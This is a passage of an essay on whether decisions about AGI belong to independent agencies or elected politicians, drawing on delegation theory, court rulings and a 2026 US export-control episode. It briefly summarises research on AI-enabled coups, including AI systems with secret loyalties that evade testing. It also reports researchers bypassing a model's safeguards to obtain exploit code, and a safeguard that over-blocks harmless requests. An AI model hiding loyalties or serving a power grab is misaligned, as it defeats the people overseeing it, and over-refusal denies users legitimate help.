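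The cake example also shows why politicians will not want to delegate redistribution, whatever voters prefer. This weakens a common argument for the narrow view, which is that democracies almost never delegate taxation. Politicians may keep control of taxation because it helps incumbents win elections.

Some evidence supports the assumption about incentives. *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution* (Enikolopov 2010) found that American local governments had significantly more full-time public employees when their chief executive was elected rather than appointed. The gap widened in election years, as one would expect if elected executives use public jobs to win support.

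### Tucker's tests of whether to delegate

Tucker accepts this account of incentives but thinks it would justify far too much delegation. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that governments face commitment problems almost everywhere, so a rule that allowed delegation wherever one existed could hand nearly everything to independent agencies. He names Blinder's essay as a tantalising proposal of that sort. His own tests therefore add political values to the economics. A lecture on his book, *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), reduces these tests to three.

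1. The public must have broadly settled preferences about the purpose. Tucker thinks financial stability passes, since nobody campaigns for more financial crises, and that environmental policy fails because Americans are deeply divided over it.
2. There must be a problem of credible commitment. Expertise is not enough, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician.
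3. The body must not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values. This excludes tax and social security.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the book's full list of seven criteria. The list also requires that the legislature can specify the goal and oversee the agency, that people have good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and that there are experts outside the agency who can criticise what it does. Society must also be able to give officials the kind of esteem that makes them care about meeting the goal. Under the criterion about big choices, an independent agency also should not make decisions that materially shift the distribution of political power.

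For tasks that pass, Tucker has a second set of principles on how to design the agency. Legislators should state its purpose and powers and give it an objective that outsiders can monitor. If there are several objectives, the law should rank them. A committee whose members have equal votes should make the decisions. Members should serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to appoint them all. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and enough information for people to judge its conduct and the design of the scheme. Any power for politicians to override the agency should be explicit in the law, and they should have to use it openly. The law should also settle in advance what happens if the agency reaches the limits of its powers in a disaster.

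Many existing agencies fall short. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, has to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which leaves it to decide its own purpose. Tucker is just as critical of bank supervision, which he calls a "trust us" regime. Supervisors say they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, so nobody can hold them to account until a bank fails.

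He combines the questions of legitimacy and welfare in a grid. The rows show who makes the decision now, and the columns show whether the arrangement satisfies his principles.

| | Satisfies the principles | Could satisfy them | Cannot satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent agency decides | Legitimate gain in welfare | Legitimacy problem that reform can fix | Legitimacy problem that reform cannot fix |
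| Politicians decide | Not applicable | Missed gain in welfare | Sensible |

A central bank with a clear inflation target belongs at the top left. Bank supervision belongs in the middle of the top row, because Tucker thinks politicians could approve a measurable standard for how severe a shock the system must withstand. An independent agency that set social security benefits would belong at the top right, and better procedures would not help.

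Politicians can do harm by keeping a decision that they could have delegated legitimately. Tucker gives the Securities and Exchange Commission's role in financial stability as a likely case, because Congress can influence the commission through the commission's annual budget, and politicians may welcome a boom in share prices that makes the financial system less safe. But where no design could satisfy the principles, politicians should keep control even if an expert body would make better decisions.

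### Policies that create and redistribute benefits at once

Follesdal and Hix object to Majone's distinction because most policies both create benefits and redistribute them. Opening national markets to foreign firms, for example, makes Europeans richer on average but ruins some producers who used to sell at home without competition. Even a safety rule that everyone wants will favour the firms that can meet it cheaply. Regulators limited to pure Pareto improvements will have very little to do, but if they may also make decisions that harm some people, Majone has to explain why those people should accept the result.

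Majone argues that the regulator should correct the market failure and ignore who gets what, while elected governments use taxes and welfare to compensate whomever they think deserves it. He objects to EU social policy that compensates losers because it would bring redistribution into a body that he thinks has no right to decide it.

Leaving compensation to elected politicians works well if the losses are modest and a treasury can cover them afterwards. It works badly if the regulator's decision largely determines who has power or wealth, because the losers may then be too weak to obtain compensation. It also doesn't help if the politicians never pay.

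Tucker avoids part of the difficulty by barring only "big" distributional choices and accepting small side effects, but somebody then has to decide which choices are big. The Regulatory Review essay concedes that there is no neat boundary between politics and administration, and that only politics can determine what counts as political. That position is reasonable, but it leaves the test open to public argument, which experts cannot settle by measurement.

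Follesdal and Hix have a second, more basic disagreement with Majone. They hold that democracy, even on the thinnest definition, needs rival leaders who argue over the direction of policy, and that a system without this contest is only an enlightened form of benevolent authoritarianism. This objection threatens the idea of a "broadly agreed" task, because agreement on something no party has ever contested is weak evidence of what people want. Tucker would reply that his principles permit delegation only after wide public debate, and that the legislature must keep reviewing whether to continue the scheme. This answers the objection for a new agency with a clear purpose, but not for one that politicians set up quietly and then forgot.

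### A provisional verdict on the seven AGI decisions

None of these scholars was writing about AGI, but their tests apply to it fairly directly. Of the seven decisions that an AGI authority might make, testing models against a standard meets them best. It is narrow and technical, and skill at it varies widely. Bureaucrats do better than politicians at such tasks in the Alesina–Tabellini model. Experts outside government can also check the work. A commitment problem is easy to imagine, since a government that had promised strict tests might want a national champion's model to pass when a rival country was about to release its own.

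Testers who only publish their findings are giving the kind of expert advice that Tucker thinks requires no power to decide, although they would still need protection from pressure to change those findings. The case for delegating a binding decision begins when the law attaches a consequence to a failed test. If the results stay secret, testing may become another "trust us" regime, as bank supervision did.

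Setting the safety standard is mostly a decision reserved for elected politicians, because it determines how much risk the public should bear. They could choose the level of risk and leave experts to turn it into technical requirements, much as Tucker wants them to approve the target for financial resilience.

The other decisions do worse.

- **Training.** People disagree about whether anyone should build more powerful systems at all, so there is no settled purpose for an agency to serve. The decision also rests on a forecast.
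- **Deployment.** Releasing a system that can do most cognitive work would create large gains for some people and cost others their livelihoods. A safety agency could not compensate them. A legislature could narrow the task by providing that any model which passes the tests may go into use, but it would then have made the main decision itself.
- **Access.** Choosing which firms, agencies or people may use AGI is a distributive choice almost by definition. It may also shift political power, which Tucker's criteria specifically exclude. This is Blinder's dilemma in an acute form, because the firms that want access will lobby whoever decides.
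- **Sharing with other states.** This is foreign policy, where preferences change and nobody can write a lasting mission in advance.

An emergency halt is harder to classify. A short halt that follows automatically from a defined test result resembles testing, and an independent body could probably order it under Tucker's principles. The longer a halt lasts, the more it becomes a decision about training or deployment, and the stronger the case for requiring the legislature's consent.

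This verdict depends on several premises that people can reasonably doubt. One is that testers can do their work without making value judgements of their own. Philosophers who write about inductive risk deny this, because anyone who decides how much evidence is enough must weigh the harms of being wrong. Another is that outsiders can measure the safety of AGI well enough to tell whether the agency has done its job. The verdict also assumes that unelected bodies have no right to make large distributive choices, a claim the philosopher Peter Dietsch disputes.

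Majone and Tucker leave the large choices to elected majorities on the premise that voters can remove those majorities and the losers can win the next election. An incumbent who controlled the training and use of AGI might be able to prevent that. Reserving those decisions for elected politicians would then weaken the accountability that justified reserving them.

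## The case for taking AGI decisions away from elected incumbents

Incumbents, the people and parties now holding elected office, have a great deal to gain or lose from decisions about AGI. The legal rule for judges in this position is *nemo judex in sua causa*, or "nobody should be judge in their own cause." In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) holds that this rule applies to elected politicians as much as to judges.

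A judge who owns shares in a company has to withdraw from its case, without anyone having to prove that she is biased. Even if she ruled honestly and correctly, outsiders could not tell her ruling from a corrupt one, so the losing side would have little reason to accept it. Incumbents who decide about AGI are in the same position. Voters can usually punish a government that serves itself, but they may be unable to if it controls AGI. Decisions about AGI should therefore go to people who don't have the same stake in them, even when those decisions involve contested values or create winners and losers.

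### What incumbents stand to gain

An incumbent's most dangerous interest is staying in power. A government with exclusive access to the strongest models could use them to plan campaigns, tailor messages to individual voters and search for legal grounds to prosecute its opponents. This interest matters mainly for decisions about access, especially about who inside government may use AGI and for what.

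A government facing an election would also like the gains from a new system to arrive before the vote and the layoffs to come after it. If it controls permission to deploy, it can rush through a model that will lift share prices and hold back one that will replace office workers. Richard Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve before an election is the obvious precedent. Timing releases around elections is a serious abuse because the easiest way to bring a release forward is to shorten the testing.

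Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a decision about a model is nearly always a decision about a company that officials know well. Officials can reward a friendly company with quick approval, early access or contracts, and make a hostile one wait. Even if they never use this power, a company that expects to need a favour will be careful about what it says in public.

This applies even to well-meaning politicians, since an incumbent may sincerely believe that the country is safer with him in office. The three interests are also spread unevenly across government. Legislators care about the timing of a boom as much as ministers do, but the executive commands the agencies that would use AGI and deals directly with the firms. Part of the case for independence therefore applies to presidents and prime ministers but not to legislatures.

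### Ely and Pettit on when to distrust politicians

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, asked in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) when judges should overrule elected politicians. He thought judges should not impose their own values on the country. He compared their proper role to that of an antitrust regulator, who steps in only when the market has stopped working and doesn't set prices. In his account, the political market fails when those in office block the channels of political change to keep their rivals out, or when a majority's representatives systematically disadvantage a minority out of hostility or prejudice.

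Tennessee's unequal electoral districts are an example. The legislature did not redraw them for 60 years after 1901, although many people had moved to the cities, so a rural vote counted for far more than an urban one. City voters could not fix this at the polls, because the legislators who would have had to change the districts were elected from them. In 1962 the Supreme Court let courts hear such complaints. Ely thought elected representatives were the last people to trust with deciding whether such a failure had occurred.

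A governing party with exclusive use of AGI might block political change far more thoroughly than old district lines did. Ely's theory therefore supports independent control over any AGI decision that incumbents could use to entrench themselves. It gives much less support for taking decisions about release timing away from them, because voters can still punish a government for a badly timed release. Ely was also writing about courts that review what others have done, which is a smaller power than running an agency.

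Pettit goes further because he thinks democracy should make government follow the considerations that people accept as relevant in public argument, such as general prosperity or fairness to the poor. Most people think democracy lets a nation assert its collective will, which would make every transfer of power to appointed officials a loss. On Pettit's view, elections help to find policies that the publicly accepted considerations support, since parties compete to offer them. Elections are worse at stopping policies that serve only a faction, because the faction may be the majority or the people in office. To stop those policies, citizens need ways to contest a decision in front of someone who did not make it.

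Pettit compares citizens in this role to a newspaper's editors, who don't write the articles but can send them back. Editors also save themselves trouble by giving authors rules in advance. Independent auditors, statisticians and electoral commissioners do something similar in politics by taking over decisions that would tempt any politician to cheat. In notes for a later lecture, Pettit (2024) argues that voters shouldn't elect these officials, because elections would give them motives that might conflict with the job.

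Pettit's examples separate him most clearly from Majone, Blinder and Tucker. He wants parliament to appoint a commission on criminal sentencing made up of experts, people with a range of opinions and representatives of the public. It would write guidelines and judge changes by their total costs and benefits. He points to the 1988 US presidential campaign, in which George Bush used one terrible crime by a prisoner on leave to present Michael Dukakis as soft on crime, although crime figures in Dukakis's state compared well with those elsewhere. Politicians learned from this never to seem less outraged than a rival. Pettit proposes a similar body for prostitution and drugs, because he thinks voters treat these questions as a test of their ideals and ignore which policy does the least harm.

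These are disputes about values, and they would fail Tucker's tests. For Pettit, a conflict of interest can justify delegation by itself, whether or not people agree on the aim or can measure the result. His examples carry over to AGI. After one vivid accident, parties might compete to demand the longest halt. In quieter times, a few developers with billions at stake could out-lobby millions of people who would each lose a little. To counter lobbying, Pettit recommends a deliberative poll, which brings together a random sample of perhaps 300 people and gives them time and information before asking for their opinions.

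Electoral interests affect nearly everything politicians do, so this argument could justify as much delegation as Tucker feared the commitment problem would. Pettit's safeguard is what he calls hands-off control, in which parliament keeps ultimate authority over a commission but stays out of individual decisions. Ely's theory suggests a sharper limit, based on whether voters could still correct the decision afterwards.

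### Electoral boundaries and military bases

Britain has four boundary commissions, one for each of its nations, and a judge leads the work of each. The law fixes the number of seats and requires most of them to have electorates within 5 per cent of the average. The commissions publish proposals, hear objections and send final recommendations to ministers. Parliament used to have to approve the result, so incumbents could still block it. In 1969 the home secretary, James Callaghan, put new boundaries to the House of Commons and had his own party vote them down, because Labour was likely to lose seats under them. In 2013 MPs postponed another review by five years. An act of 2020 removed parliament's vote, and the next set of boundaries took effect without one.

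California took more care in choosing its commissioners. Voters created the Citizens Redistricting Commission in 2008 and gave it the power to draw congressional districts in 2010. State auditors screen the applicants, legislative leaders may strike some names, and a random draw picks the first eight members, who choose the other six. The commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party, and a map needs votes from all three groups. Under the legislature's previous map, only one of the state's 53 congressional seats changed party in five elections. In 2012, the first election under the commission's map, seven incumbents lost. California introduced a new kind of primary election at about the same time, so we can't attribute all of the change to the commission.

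In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map to gain seats, at President Trump's urging. California's Democrats responded by asking voters to replace the commission's map with a partisan one until the end of the decade, and nearly two thirds agreed. A state that restrains its own politicians may lose out to one that doesn't, and an AGI authority would face the same pressure in a race between countries.

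Closing American military bases was harder, because it openly created winners and losers. Most members of Congress accepted that the country had too many bases, but each would fight to keep the ones in their own state or district. A 1977 law let them obstruct closures, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next ten years. After a first commission in 1988, Congress passed an act in 1990 that set up the following procedure.

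1. The Defense Department publishes its criteria and proposes a list of bases to close.
2. An independent commission holds public hearings and amends the list. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent, after consulting congressional leaders.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list. If he rejects it, the commission may revise it once.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the whole list within 45 days.

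Because of the last step, no member of Congress had to vote to close a base. Opponents needed a majority in both houses to block the closures, and probably two thirds to override a veto, and they never succeeded. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than a hundred major bases, and the Defense Department estimates the savings at about 12 billion dollars a year.

Closing a military base could cost a town thousands of jobs, so on a strict reading of the narrow view, no commission should have chosen which bases to close. The procedure was acceptable largely because Congress had approved the aim and the method before its members knew whose bases would be on the list. That is a reason to design an AGI authority early, before firms and parties know which of them its decisions will hurt.

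Incumbents found ways around this procedure too. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the list but promised to keep much of the work at two large air force depots, in California and Texas, by giving it to private contractors. His critics in Congress accused him of politicizing the process, and the next round was not until 2005. Congress has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another.

### Why voters don't reward prevention

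Incumbents might neglect AGI safety simply because voters don't reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US spending on natural disasters with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. The paper estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of future damage. Even if the true figure were a third of that, a government trying to limit damage would spend much more on preparedness than one seeking votes.

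Gasper and Reeves (2011) found more favorable evidence about voters in county-level results from presidential and gubernatorial elections between 1970 and 2006. Voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, which no politician can control, but they reacted far more strongly to how officials responded. This is good evidence that voters pay attention. It fits the finding on preparedness, because voters can easily see how officials respond to a disaster but don't notice a flood that does no harm.

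Safety work on AGI is more like disaster preparedness than disaster relief. Voters notice when a government delays a product they want to use, but not the accident that the delay prevented. This argument relies on an analogy, though, and AGI may worry people more than floods do. Politicians' short horizons are also a weaker reason for delegation than a conflict of interest. A politician who neglects prevention is doing what voters reward, so an independent body that overrules him is protecting voters from their own inattention. Some people will think voters are entitled to be inattentive.

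### Using AGI to stay in power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of how a leader could entrench himself. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as political strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage a coup with it.

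Even dictators need soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out instructions, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that a government can't antagonise the police and the army too much, and that they may decline to follow some orders. A leader who could replace these people with AI would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: an AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader, it could have secret loyalties that tests fail to detect, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

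In one scenario, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security. He alone has access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides with finely targeted campaigns. He surveils the population, brings selective lawsuits against opponents, and carries out a cyberattack that investigators attribute to a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition. Many of the early steps would look lawful, so voters and courts might have no obvious moment to object.

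AI could also weaken democracy more gradually. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as some oil-rich governments do now. Cheap AI labour would let officials exercise legal powers they now leave unused for lack of staff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* adds that whoever leads in the technology could use a temporary advantage to shape regulation and make that advantage permanent.

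Davidson and colleagues describe AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and they don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, though elected leaders in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela dismantled checks on their own power. Even a modest probability of an AI-enabled coup is enough for the argument, however, because the coup's leaders might stay in power indefinitely, and no later election could reverse it.

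Davidson and colleagues' argument supports independent bodies that check how the executive uses AGI, but it counts against letting any body, including an independent agency, control AGI alone. In the scenario, a central agency makes the coup possible, and giving its director a fixed term would not make the concentration of power safe. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. They want several independent parties to share the capabilities, the legislature to build its own technical expertise, and no individual to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

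### The restrictions of June 2026

Incumbents' interest in rewarding and punishing firms is no longer hypothetical. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took one leading developer's best models offline. It also approved the first customers for another developer's best models, and people still disagree about why it took these steps.

Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic were already bad. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, and the company sued, as O'Brien recounts.

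On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On 12 June officials argued with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in several tense calls. Fortune (2026) reports that a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived just after 5 p.m.

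The letter used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models without government approval, whether they were inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that recorded him losing access to Fable at 9.59 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

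On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. It did not name the roughly 20 customers, and it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Hours later Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to US organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

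#### Security or retaliation

Officials said they acted for security reasons. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The White House also told Axios that Anthropic had earlier given a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without any threat of export controls. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Amodei had declined the administration's request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. A senior White House official told Politico, as relayed by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for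 hours to work with us".

Others linked the order to the earlier disputes, but Sacks and a White House official both denied the connection. Anthropic did not allege one in its statement and called the order a misunderstanding. But officials spoke about the company in personal terms. One told Axios "They screwed us", and the administration resented the company for enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom it viewed as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction for a loss of trust.

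The technical case for the order looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI, said it had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly".

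Several facts count against simple retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer and had no obvious reason to hurt it. The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had a less contentious relationship. It lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often. A sincere fear of hackers, made worse by dislike of the company, would explain most of what happened, but the public record can't establish the motive.

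Much more is known about the procedure. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed it. The government had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company, which does not require the sign-offs that an ordinary export licence does. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. The rule against judging one's own cause exists for situations like this, in which officials could have followed the same procedure for an honest decision or a vindictive one and outsiders could not have told the difference.

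The episode also changed how companies deal with the government. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the officially voluntary path in the June executive order. Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access to new models, dedicated staff and significant computing power. These measures may all be sensible, but a company can't easily refuse officials who can take its main product offline in an afternoon.

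An independent authority might well have acted on Amazon's warning too, but it would have had no lawsuit with the company and no election to win, and a statute could have required it to publish its reasons. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Who appoints the board

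Somebody has to appoint the members of an independent authority, and it is usually the incumbents whose self-interest the authority is supposed to keep out. Staggered terms are the standard remedy. Suppose that seven members serve for 14 years each and one seat falls vacant every two years, as the law provides for the Federal Reserve's governors. A president who serves one term then fills two seats. One who serves two terms fills four, and so gains a majority only near the end. (In practice members often leave early, which speeds this up.)

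A delay of about seven years is valuable if it outlasts the incumbent, but it requires a board whose seats are already filled. When a legislature creates a new authority, every seat is empty, so the politicians then in office may appoint all seven members at once, perhaps in the years when the most important decisions about AGI come up. Insulation would then protect their choices from their successors, which might strongly appeal to an incumbent who expected to lose the next election.

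Better appointment rules can reduce the problem. California's random draw leaves politicians only a limited power to strike names. A legislature could require a supermajority for the first board, or divide the seats among several appointing bodies. The base-closure commissions dissolved after each round, so their members had no chance to seek reappointment or expand the institution.

Members of a permanent authority would have interests of their own, including the hope of a later job with a developer. The rule against judging one's own cause applies to them too. They shouldn't set their own budget or interpret the limits of their mandate without court review.

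Insulation therefore delays self-interest more than it removes it, but it can also force incumbents to act openly. Callaghan had to ask his party to vote in the House of Commons against fair boundaries, and California's Democrats had to win a referendum, whereas Lutnick needed only a letter. Publicity protects against favours to firms and releases timed for elections, because voters can still punish incumbents for them. It protects much less against an incumbent who wants to stay in power permanently, since he has to defeat the safeguards only once and may have AGI to help him.

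## The case for keeping AGI decisions under elected control

Some people who fear that incumbents will misuse AGI still want elected politicians to control it, because an unelected board can also abuse its power or make a terrible mistake, and voters cannot dismiss it. Supporters of elected control disagree about which politicians should have it. On the executive version, every official who uses the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. On the legislative version, the power belongs to the legislature, which may delegate tasks but must keep making the large decisions itself. Supporters of the legislative version think insulating decisions from elected politicians is a fault even when the insulation works as intended.

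### Answering to voters through the president

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of the executive version. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five commissioners serve seven-year terms. The law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Slaughter and a colleague without alleging any of these, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that he could. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

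Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, who can't carry out all the laws alone. In his view, the officials who help are using the president's power, and the president can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. James Madison called this a "chain of dependence", in which officials depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

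Roberts borrowed Alexander Hamilton's argument for putting one person in charge instead of a committee. Hamilton wrote that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because its members can blame each other. Roberts added that people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when there is a single president.

He also denied that independent agencies escape politics, arguing that an agency shielded from the president often just becomes more subservient to Congress. He cited, among other sources, a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

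Much of the opinion concerns what Americans intended in 1787 and 1789, which has no bearing on whether a country like Germany should insulate an AGI authority from elected control, but its argument about accountability applies more widely. Suppose an independent board lets a developer deploy a model, and three years later the model causes a disaster. Some of the members who voted for deployment have left. The president who appointed them is out of office, and his successor says truthfully that he had no power to interfere. Voters then have nobody to punish, whereas they would have known whom to blame if the president had made the decision. A president who expects to be blamed has some reason to be careful, although the reason is weaker because voters tend to overlook disasters that were prevented.

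### The dissent's reply

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability to voters is valuable, but she thought stability and the impartial administration of the law are constitutional values too. Officials who can lose their jobs over any decision have a strong reason to decide as the president would like. She cited Joseph Story, a 19th-century justice, who feared that an unchecked power of dismissal would turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president".

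Sotomayor also thought the majority had exaggerated the old agencies' independence. The president often names an agency's chair, can influence its budget, and could always dismiss commissioners for neglecting their duties. The FTC's priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, even though its members had protection from dismissal. Once a president can dismiss members at will, other safeguards stop working. The law limits each party to three of the FTC's five seats, but a president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. At the time of the ruling, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

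Her last reply was about who should weigh these values against each other. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision when they built the modern government, so elected politicians had chosen insulation and unelected judges were now forbidding it. Roberts answers that Congress can't give away a power that the Constitution assigns to someone else. He may be right about the law, but the executive version of the argument from democracy keeps decisions with one elected politician by overriding what hundreds of others voted for.

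Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of the dissenters' worry. Congress gave independent agencies wide powers to write rules and judge cases, perhaps because presidents could not easily control them. Now the president controls them all. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability is a good thing but "cannot be the only thing". He imagined a business out of favour with the White House. It might survive an investigation by one agency, but then a second agency could outlaw one of its trade practices and a third could try it in its own tribunal.

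He also described a ratchet in which Congress can grant a power by a simple majority but needs two thirds of both houses to take it back from a president who wants to keep it, because the president will veto the bill. This matters for an AGI authority because defenders of delegation, including Blinder and Tucker, rely on the legislature's ability to withdraw powers it has granted, and in the United States that ability is much weaker than it appears.

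### What American law now allows

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled the other way on the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court held 5–4 that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to respond. It left open whether the president had good cause to dismiss her. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities.

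The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can remove senior executive officials at will. The exception rests on history, because the Supreme Court treats the Fed as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and put largely beyond the president's control. An AGI authority has no such predecessor, and Congress probably can't place one inside the Fed, because the Court's majority was careful not to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

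Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority gave only a historical answer. The Court accepts that even a suspicion of political manipulation can seriously harm a central bank. Such suspicion could be as damaging to safety tests on a model that the president's friends or enemies built.

Congress has some room to insulate an AGI body from presidential control, but not much. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive powers. An authority that licensed training runs or ordered halts would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss its heads. But the Court also said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and it distinguished enforcement from powers to investigate and inform. An insulated body that tested models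 and reported to Congress might therefore be constitutional. Of the seven AGI decisions, testing is the only one that Congress has a reasonable prospect of insulating, and only while the tests have no binding consequences.

### The president as guardrail

In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies called for slower development, after a former Anthropic safety researcher warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Trump replied on Truth Social on 14 September. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". TheWrap's headline for Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart* (2026) described the post as a claim that he alone could keep AI safe.

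Trump's post sounds like the executive version, but it relies on the president's personal qualities and omits the accountability to voters that makes that version democratic. Roberts defended a president whom voters can watch and replace, and he added that the president is "not all powerful". The threat of replacement is also weaker than usual for Trump, because the Constitution bars him from winning a third term. Voters who dislike what he does with AI can punish only his party.

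In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, reads the post as a warning. He argues that after *Slaughter* any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, however it was designed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency exists. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury wants a body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, that would report to a Treasury official. Gadinis points out that each proposal would leave final authority with an official whom the president can fire.

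He slightly overstates what *Slaughter* changed, because presidents could always dismiss the heads of cabinet departments. But the ruling removes the obvious alternative of giving the same powers to a commission whose members are protected from dismissal.

Gadinis would instead have a private board write the standards and independent auditors check that developers meet them. His model is international accounting. A group of professional bodies began writing common accounting rules in 1973, but it remained a members' organisation until America's securities regulator refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 its standard-setting board became independent of the industry that paid for it. Public regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

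A board like that would be hard for a president to capture, but it would be less accountable to voters than the FTC ever was. That may be acceptable for the technical details of an audit. But if the board also decided how much risk the public should bear, it would be making a decision that even Majone and Tucker leave to elected politicians.

### A legislature that keeps deciding

The legislative version starts from a different complaint, that elected governments shouldn't leave important distributive choices to central bankers. Jens van 't Klooster makes this argument in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020). After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought enormous quantities of bonds and other assets. These purchases raised the value of what richer households already owned, so the banks' choice of instruments affected who gained and who lost.

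His argument shows how a mandate can become too broad even if its wording stays the same. Legislators who told a central bank to keep prices stable were thinking of interest rates and had not considered whether it should buy trillions in assets for the same purpose. An AGI mandate could go out of date much faster. A law that let an agency approve "safe" models might look narrow while the models help programmers, but very broad once they can replace most office workers.

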